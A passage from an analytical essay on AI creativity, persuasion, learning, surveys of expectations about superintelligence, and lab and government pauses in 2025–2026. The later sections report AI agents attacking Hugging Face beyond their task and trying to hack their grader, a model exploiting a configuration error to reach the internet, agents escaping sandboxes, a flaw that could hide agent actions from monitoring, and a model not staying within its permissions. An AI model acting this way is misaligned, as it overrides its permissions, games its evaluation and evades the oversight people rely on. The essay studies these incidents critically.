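
The study is a limited guide to literature because its stories were only eight sentences long, its writers were not selected for creative talent, and its AI ideas came from one 2023 model. Later evidence mostly agrees with it. *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, a 2026 article, summarises research in which AI assistance gave people more ideas but did not increase the variety among them, and sometimes reduced it. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* describes AI as "a creative equalizer and a creative homogenizer at the same time", and *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* says the effects depend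 on how people and AI divide the work. But these are reviews, and the last relies on Doshi and Hauser's finding for the loss of variety, so the later evidence is less independent than it looks.

Go players departed from familiar sequences earlier in the game after they began learning from machines. A plausible reason for the contrast with the story writers is that Go players had inherited habits that a stronger program could show were mistaken, while the writers had no shared habit to break and picked one up from the AI. If so, toolmakers could preserve variety by showing different people different ideas, or by asking writers for their own idea first. Publishers and schools could also avoid relying on a single model.

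### AI against champion debaters

Experiments on judgement measure how easily a capable machine can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with nearly 19,000 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

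| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Go professionals learned much more from AI, but they had years to do it.

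The AI's main advantage was probably volume. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between 13 groups of persuaders, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When more of their partner's claims were false, people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

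So a person who notices that an AI has changed their mind has learned very little about whether the AI is right. This is a problem for humility about judgement, because deferring to a machine makes sense only if there is other evidence that it is reliable. Regulators could respond by limiting the length and speed of messages in political campaigns, which would not require anyone to decide which arguments were true. But this would also slow down an AI that was correcting a false belief.

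In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by 7 pence. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected money for this charity for seven years.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the first three experiments about the same policies again. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people from the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, the researchers detected no remaining effect on their giving. One conversation with a persuasive AI therefore does little lasting damage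 to people's independence. But many people now talk to an assistant every day, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text for a median of about 14 minutes. A friend or family doctor might do much better against an AI than a debating champion the listener has never met.

### Following an adviser that is often wrong

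In the school trial, Bastani and colleagues also found that the plain chatbot helped pupils less during practice on problems where it made more mistakes. They estimated that on problems it always got right, pupils with the chatbot scored about 36 points out of 100 higher than pupils with a textbook. Each rise of ten percentage points in its rate of faulty reasoning cut this advantage by about 4.5 points. If the effect follows a straight line, pupils with the chatbot would score about 9 points lower than those with the textbook alone on a problem where its reasoning was always wrong, which suggests that some pupils gave up answers they could have found themselves.

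Yet pupils who only wanted practice marks had reason to follow the chatbot, because it was right 51% of the time and they earned only 28% of the marks without it. A deference calculation would have favoured accepting its answers, but pupils who accepted them would have learned less by the end of the session. The calculation covers only whether today's answer is right. Pupils and trainee doctors also work to improve their skills, so the sensible rule for them is to attempt an answer before seeing the machine's.

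FutureEd reports on a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, and on the fear that "cognitive surrender" is spreading from mathematics to writing and science. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and its results are not enough to establish that this spread is happening.

### Unaided tests, stronger models and whole societies

The learning trials and the colonoscopy study all measure what people can do after AI is taken away. People need some unaided skills to use AI well, including debugging, which Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested. A critic could say that unaided scores matter little if AI is always available and always better, just as nobody judges accountants by their long division. That objection holds only for skills that people don't need for noticing or correcting AI's mistakes. Losing those skills may still be sad, but it isn't dangerous.

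Most of these studies used old AI models. The school trial used GPT-4, the programmers had GPT-4o, and only the persuasion experiments used models from 2026. A stronger model would have made fewer mistakes in the Turkish classrooms, which would have raised practice scores further and given pupils even less reason to think for themselves, but it would also have been a better tutor. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis of many earlier studies, found no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, or between short and long courses. That is some reason to expect the results to carry over to newer models, but both versions of ChatGPT only answered questions. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from agents that do the whole job, since using one takes even less thought than typing a question.

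The studies are also too short to show whether small losses add up. The programmers' trial took about an hour, the Turkish trial four lessons, and the longest follow-up ten months. If each generation of teachers passed on 95% of what it knew and nobody made up the rest, about 60% would remain after ten generations. An exam at the end of a lesson can't show whether later teachers would make up the loss.

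None of these studies observes a whole society, either. The Turkish pupils relied on a chatbot for part of a lesson in a school that still had a mathematics teacher, a human examiner and classmates who did the work themselves. In a stagnating society, the teachers, examiners and classmates would be changing too. Researchers could get closer to observing this by comparing regions whose schools adopt AI in different years and following the pupils into work. They would need to start before every region had adopted it, while there were still regions without AI to compare with.

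## Surveys of what experts and the public expect and want

Following whole regions for a generation would show what AI does to a society, but nobody has those results yet. Surveys are quicker, and they can show what people expect AI to do and, separately, what they want from it. A voter can expect superintelligence within five years and want the government to forbid it, and a researcher who hopes for it may think it is a century away.

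### What 386 experts expect

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 4,000 people to answer questions about AI between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. Those invited included AI executives, critics, officials, graduate students and academics in fields from law to neuroscience. Anderson and Rainie (2026) report in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* that 386 people answered at least one question, and 251 of them wrote a reply to an open-ended one.

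Of those who answered, 82% expected AI to play a "significantly larger role" in daily life and key systems within ten years. Most (56%) thought AI would by then "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That phrase is broad enough to cover both a navigation app influencing a driver's route and an AI deciding a country's budget.

About 53% of the experts expected most people to be very or somewhat resilient, and 45% expected little or no resilience. They split almost evenly on whether people would be satisfied with AI's influence, with 31% expecting more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32% the reverse and 33% an equal amount of each. All these answers are predictions, so an expert who expects AI to guide most decisions may still dread it.

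Anderson and Rainie describe the exercise as non-scientific because the sample was not random. There were fewer than a tenth as many replies as invitations, and people who think AI will matter a great deal are more likely to take the time to reply. If only 60% of the people invited expected a much larger role for AI, but they were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the result would still be 82%. Even if everyone had replied, the answers would represent only the people the center invited, not experts as a whole.

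### The "institutions-first" agenda

The essays are more useful than the percentages because they give reasons. Most of the writers thought individual grit would not be enough and that institutions had to change first. They wanted governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, require independent safety audits before release, and tax companies in ways that discourage replacing people. Some wanted employers to forbid AI in certain areas of work.

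Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that individuals can't realistically find the errors and bias in complex systems, so they need courts, regulators and ombudspersons to do it (quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). This is convincing, because a regulator can compare thousands of job rejections and notice a pattern that a single rejected applicant can't see.

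The agenda reflects what these experts want, but the center encouraged it by asking what actions "must we take right now", so nearly anyone who replied would recommend something. The essays are therefore better evidence of which remedies the experts favour than of how many think a remedy is urgent.

A few of the essays fit the four responses:

| Response | Writer | View | Expected or wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
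| Stagnation | Roger Spitz | People may come to rely dangerously on systems they don't understand, which he calls "superstupidity" | Feared |
| Replacement | Thomas Laudal | Humans will give up if AI may substitute for them in every area of life | Feared |
| Replacement | Stephen Downes | A continuing need for leaders, educators and professionals would mean the AI revolution had failed | Wanted, for these roles |
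| Reprioritisation | Michael Wollowski | People without jobs might turn to friendship, spiritual practice and other cultures | Thought possible |
| Humility | Marc Rotenberg | Some uses of AI should be prohibited because their harm is irreversible | Wanted |

Rotenberg's view, much like Jonas's, is one of humility about ambition. Other essays fit none of the four responses. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst, expects people to rise to the challenge as they have before, and Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank, doubts that AI will become intelligent in the next 20 years.

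Many of the writers also predicted that most people would accept AI's influence passively. This resembles Danaher's fear, but it is a prediction by experts about other people and adds little to the experiments on what AI users actually do.

### When experts expect AI to surpass people

Surveys of timelines use a more specific milestone than a larger role for AI. AI Impacts (2022), a research group that surveys AI researchers, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Machines could therefore meet the definition even if people keep relational work, as Imas expects.

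In late 2023, 2,778 researchers gave a combined estimate of a 50% chance that machines could automate every task by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that answers are sensitive to framing, so the group keeps asking its questions in several forms.

A forecast date can also depend on an unstated condition. An expert might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does arrive, an even chance of arriving by 2050. That expert would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, so a headline saying they "expect AGI in 2050" would overstate their confidence.

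The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow scenario, it is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened.

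A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, but had reported the answers as the probability of that scenario. The institute corrected its report. The post also describes an earlier survey by the institute in which a change of wording altered people's estimates of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Because wording can affect answers this much, a difference of a few years between two expert surveys means little.

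The public seems to expect powerful AI sooner than experts do. Zhang (2019), a survey by the Center for the Governance of AI, found that Americans gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years. However, the survey used a less demanding definition, which only requires machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person.

### Whether people want superintelligence built

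In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit headed by Max Tegmark, released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, along with a poll of 2,000 American adults. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted the poll between 29 September and 5 October. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), participants read short descriptions of the technologies and answered questions about their benefits and risks.

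The institute reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should wait until it was proven safe and controllable. According to *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* in Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the institute, 30% said never and 34% said only after such proof.

Only 5% of the Americans surveyed wanted development to go "as quickly as possible", but around half expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards". About half (49%) also expected superhuman AI within five years.

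The poll also asked people to rate reasons against developing advanced AI, and they rated extinction, enfeeblement and the concentration of power highest. The high rating for enfeeblement is a rare sign that the public cares about stagnation, though respondents might not have thought of it if it hadn't been on the list.

Pollsters asked related questions several times in autumn 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a survey by the firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The firm asked whether companies should build it and what would happen if they did, and 61% of respondents thought humans would keep little or no control. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports on a survey that Public First conducted for Politico in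 mid-September, while warnings by current and former Anthropic employees were in the news. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers YouGov's survey for the broadcaster, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

| Pollster and date | People asked | What they were choosing between | Result |
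|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Several answers on superhuman AI, including "never" and "only once safe" | 30% never, 34% only once safe |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pausing AI development or continuing it | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Stopping AI, slowing it down or other answers | Very few stop, many more slow down |
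| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Supporting or opposing companies that build superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

### How the wording changes the answer

The rise in opposition to superintelligence between the two Bryson Gillette polls, from 30% to 58% in a year, could come entirely from a change in the answer options. The 2025 poll let people say "only once safe", and the later poll had no conditional option. Opposition would reach 58% without anyone changing their mind if everyone who had said "never" and about four-fifths of those who had said "only once safe" answered "oppose" in the later poll.

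Answers also depend on which kind of AI the question covers. Very few people in the YouGov survey wanted to stop AI altogether, but someone can welcome AI in medical research and office software while opposing superintelligence. Many respondents also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

The wording of a question may shift a poll's result by several points. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans about a pause on some AI research, and estimated that 51% supported it and 25% opposed it. YouGov had found 58–61% support across several versions of the question. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral framing might explain the difference. A pollster could test this by randomly splitting one sample in half and giving each half a different wording.

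Questions about worry are especially easy to misread because a person can be concerned about something they think has a 2% chance of happening. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of people concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but this doesn't mean that 73% expect disaster. In the Public First survey two weeks earlier, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk.

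Support for regulation depends much less on how the question is worded. In 2025, 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and in Quinnipiac's poll 86% supported independent safety standards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative the pollsters offered. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Politicians can therefore be fairly sure that most Americans want stricter rules and slower progress, but much less sure that most want a permanent ban. All of these polls were American, and American adults are only about 3% of the people superintelligence would affect.

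### Being succeeded by AI, and life without work

Pollsters mainly asked whether to build powerful AI, how fast and under what rules. The results don't show whether people would accept AI as humanity's heir, as successionists recommend, or how they would spend their time if machines did all the work.

The Future of Life Institute (2017) came closer by asking readers of Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, in an online survey, which of his twelve outcomes they preferred. Anyone could take part, so the survey measured the views of people who had found the website. In one outcome, "Descendants", people feel like the proud parents of the AI that replaces them. The same outcome would probably get a different answer if the question began with the death of the last human. A fair question about succession would at least have to specify whether people had chosen to die out and whether their successors were conscious.

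Polls about jobs don't show what people would do without work. About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, but they may value their work, their wages or both. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the pollsters that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. His answer doesn't show whether he would miss the driving or only the money. Reprioritisation would be much easier for him if he would miss only the money. Pollsters could find out by asking people how they would spend their week if they received their present income for life, whether or not they worked.

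### Arguments about protectors, successors and work

Long interviews offer another kind of evidence, because speakers usually have time to explain their views. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) analysed 463 episodes, up to April 2025, of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures. They had two AI models separately break each opinion about AI into a conclusion and its premises, which could be current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions or moral judgements. A third model combined the results, producing 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

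The AI researcher Yann LeCun concludes that sudden extinction by AI is implausible. His premises are that AGI will arrive gradually, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that people will improve its safety step by step, as they did with jet engines. Someone who disagrees can identify which premise they reject.

Truong and colleagues counted 20 optimistic and 16 pessimistic chains of argument about whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. The most common optimistic argument, found in six chains, was that AI would help people survive dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. The most common pessimistic argument, found in seven, was that AI would make humans obsolete and become the dominant species.

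In four of the 20 optimistic chains, AI carries life from Earth, or humanity's legacy, into space even if biological humans die. Two of the pessimistic chains start from nearly the same forecast, that machines can repair themselves and will outlast fragile humans. These speakers agree about what may happen but not about whether it would be good. Truong and colleagues conclude that disputes about AI risk involve no significant disagreement on moral values. That may be true of most of the debate, but it isn't true of the dispute over succession, which they themselves describe as partly one of "evaluations".

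They also counted 13 optimistic and 6 pessimistic chains on whether freedom from work would benefit people or deprive them of identity and purpose. At least 12 of the optimistic chains concern higher productivity, easier access to skilled work or the claim that fears of job losses are exaggerated, and they hardly touch on what people would do with their time. Four of the six pessimistic chains are about identity and purpose. Because the two groups mostly address different questions, the larger number of optimistic chains doesn't show that the case for reprioritisation is stronger.

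Stagnation appears in only one of the arguments about human survival, which is that people who depend on AI could lose the knowledge needed to maintain civilisation.

These counts measure how often guests on one podcast made an argument, not how many people believe it or whether it is sound. About 88% of the speakers were men, and academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk. People in other occupations, such as truck drivers or teachers, might have said more about what people do when their work is no longer needed.

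## What laboratories and governments did in 2025 and 2026

The actions of AI companies and governments in 2025 and 2026 show better than opinions do how institutions respond as AI overtakes people in more and more fields. A laboratory that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, a risk that a podcast guest doesn't take by calling for caution.

### Differential technological development

Differential technological development is the clearest account of how to steer technology rather than just stop it or speed it up. It means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that they arrive in a safer order. Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of long-range missiles, whose danger depends on whether an effective missile shield comes before or after many countries deploy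 them.

If a dangerous AI capability is four years away and the defence against it is six, people will be exposed for two years. If everything slows to half speed, the danger arrives after eight years and the defence after twelve, so the exposure doubles to four years. If some researchers instead move from the dangerous work to the defence, the danger might take six years and the defence five, and people would never be exposed. A pause therefore helps most if protective work continues during it.

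Nielsen also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". Alignment research, for example, protects people from an AI with aims of its own, but a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. Some dangers may have no defence except not developing the technology. In those cases the idea leads to the same conclusion as Jonas's principle, but otherwise it is more permissive.

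### A dropped pledge, a conditional pause and an open letter

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for increasingly capable models, and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic said in June that it would favour a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company argued that a laboratory that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

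Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage. Suppose two laboratories can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a result worth 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race, each gets less than if both had slowed down.

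An agreement can still hold if the choice comes up repeatedly. A laboratory that cheats gains 1 the first time but loses 1 in every later round if its rival then starts racing too. This deters cheating only if the rival notices quickly and there are later rounds. A laboratory whose AI had begun to improve itself very fast might need to cheat only once.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later, but, as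 The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, they didn't call for a stop or a pause.

### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

Earlier in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated them. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

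In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

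During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool in widely used web software, and Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions. This is an example of differential technological development, because OpenAI strengthened its defences while it stopped adding capability. The exercise also illustrates von Neumann's difficulty, since attackers could use the same kind of agent to find such flaws.

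The pause was broad but lasted only about 11 days, and OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

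On 28 September, before training resumed, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Shelving a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but the company can still use it in its own research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities. If they did so regularly, outsiders would know less and less about the most capable AI.

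### Anthropic's delay and its proposed speed limit

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because of the attack on Hugging Face and because progress had become much faster since about the summer. He attributed the faster progress mainly to recursive self-improvement, which is AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. With current models, he argued, "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

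He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised the same. In December the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories were letting evaluators in but withholding some of the promised access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

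Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. The start moved from November to January, while small-scale research continues. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more, so it is changing the order in which safety methods and more capable models arrive, as well as the speed. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and says no incident caused the delay.

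Anthropic has also paused the general release of new state-of-the-art models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article that should be read with some caution. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, had come out earlier in November. Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks counts against the strongest form of the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic did not wait for anyone else to agree, so a leading laboratory can evidently slow down alone for a short time.

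Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances the state of the art may help improve the next generation of models, though it may do safety research during that time. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend it.

Such a wait matters more as development gets faster. If a new generation takes 120 days to build, and work on the next can't start until the wait is over, a 14-day wait makes each cycle 12% longer and a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. If AI later cut the building time to 10 days, the 90-day wait would make each cycle ten times as long and allow fewer than four generations a year instead of 36. The real effect would be smaller because older models could keep helping during the wait. Laboratories could also label work as safety research when it mainly improved capability.

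### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold, and the thresholds could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. Altman said this was not a natural position for him to be excited about (Mint, *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

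This proposal is the closest any leading laboratory has come to humility about ambition, but it doesn't yet limit anything. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

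(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. The score also depends on how a company divides up the text. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/64, its perplexity on that word is 64. If the company splits the same word into two pieces, each with a probability of 1/8, the perplexity falls to 8, although the model is no better.

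Pachocki admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A laboratory could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone, which supports OpenAI's suggestion to combine perplexity with other tests.

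### Competition, money and AI's share of the research

Some rivals kept up their pace. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four advanced Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Investors also expect growth. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development.

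Laboratories also gave AI more of the work of building AI. Anthropic said that by May its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own systems. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. If both figures describe the same code, AI now writes about 6.4 times an engineer's former daily output, and the engineer writes the other 1.6. If it takes an hour to review what an engineer used to write in a day, reviewing the AI's share would take 6.4 hours, most of a working day. Engineers will be tempted to read less carefully or to let another AI do the reviewing, as in the stagnation argument.

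OpenAI's first goal in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, includes building an automated AI researcher and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". OpenAI therefore plans to automate the research but still has to find a lasting role for people in it.

### Governments and the law

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and CBS News reported in late September that he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration had nevertheless held back particular models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These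 decisions restricted who could use the models but did not limit how fast laboratories could improve them, so they were compatible with his rejection of a slowdown.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Four days earlier, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two countries. Neither measure limits development. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. This may make a limit harder to agree on. China's state newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, a reasonable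 suspicion from Beijing's position because a slowdown could preserve the American lead.

Binding laws on AI exist mainly in the European Union and some American states. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk uses of AI, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. California already requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision. Amodei had opposed it, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*.

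Congress has not passed a law to slow AI, despite public support for restraint. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help both this bill and the milder proposals from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, though Trump could veto either.

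### Telling humility from caution and commercial interest

A laboratory that pauses may have accepted that it shouldn't build what people can't govern, or it may only be repairing a fault. It may also want to look responsible to customers, recruits and investors. Amodei openly relies on this last motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, so that those companies would copy the practices. Commercial interest and caution can therefore favour the same act, and only cases where they conflict will show which is stronger.

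| Act | Response it resembles | Another explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open letter | Humility about ambition | Signatories want rules that bind their rivals | Whether they support using the tools when their own company is ahead |
| OpenAI's September pause | Humility about ambition | Repair of a known fault | Whether OpenAI would pause when nothing had escaped |
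| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Humility about ambition | Fear of blame if customers came to harm | Whether OpenAI also restricts its own use of the model |
| Anthropic's delay | Humility about ambition | Good publicity for a newly listed company | Whether Anthropic extends the delay while a rival takes its customers |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Humility about ambition | A wish to slow rivals too | Whether OpenAI accepts a limit that blocks its own next model |
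| Giving AI research to AI | Replacement | Ordinary use of a better tool | Whether staff still find and correct the AI's mistakes |

On present evidence, OpenAI's September pause looks most like ordinary caution, because it followed an escape and ended once OpenAI thought it had fixed the causes. Anthropic's delay is a better candidate for humility, since by Amodei's account nothing had gone wrong. The delay's cost to Anthropic is hard to judge. Its shares rose 5% on the day he announced the delay, but investors may have been reacting to another part of his essay, which described how Claude had sped up the company's in-house software development. Mynavi News reports that shares in several software companies fell in response.

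Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's statement says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure, and InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify its perplexity scores. The events also span less than a year, and superintelligence doesn't exist yet. A laboratory that accepts an 11-day pause now might behave differently if it believed that 11 more days of training would put it permanently ahead.

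Outsiders could test how laboratories delegate research to AI more directly than they can test motives. Embedded evaluators could plant faults in a small share of the AI's code and research proposals, in a setting where the faults could do no harm, and record how many the staff caught. If staff caught most of them year after year, AI would still be a tool that people direct. If staff caught a shrinking share while the AI took on more of the work, people would be approving research they could no longer judge.
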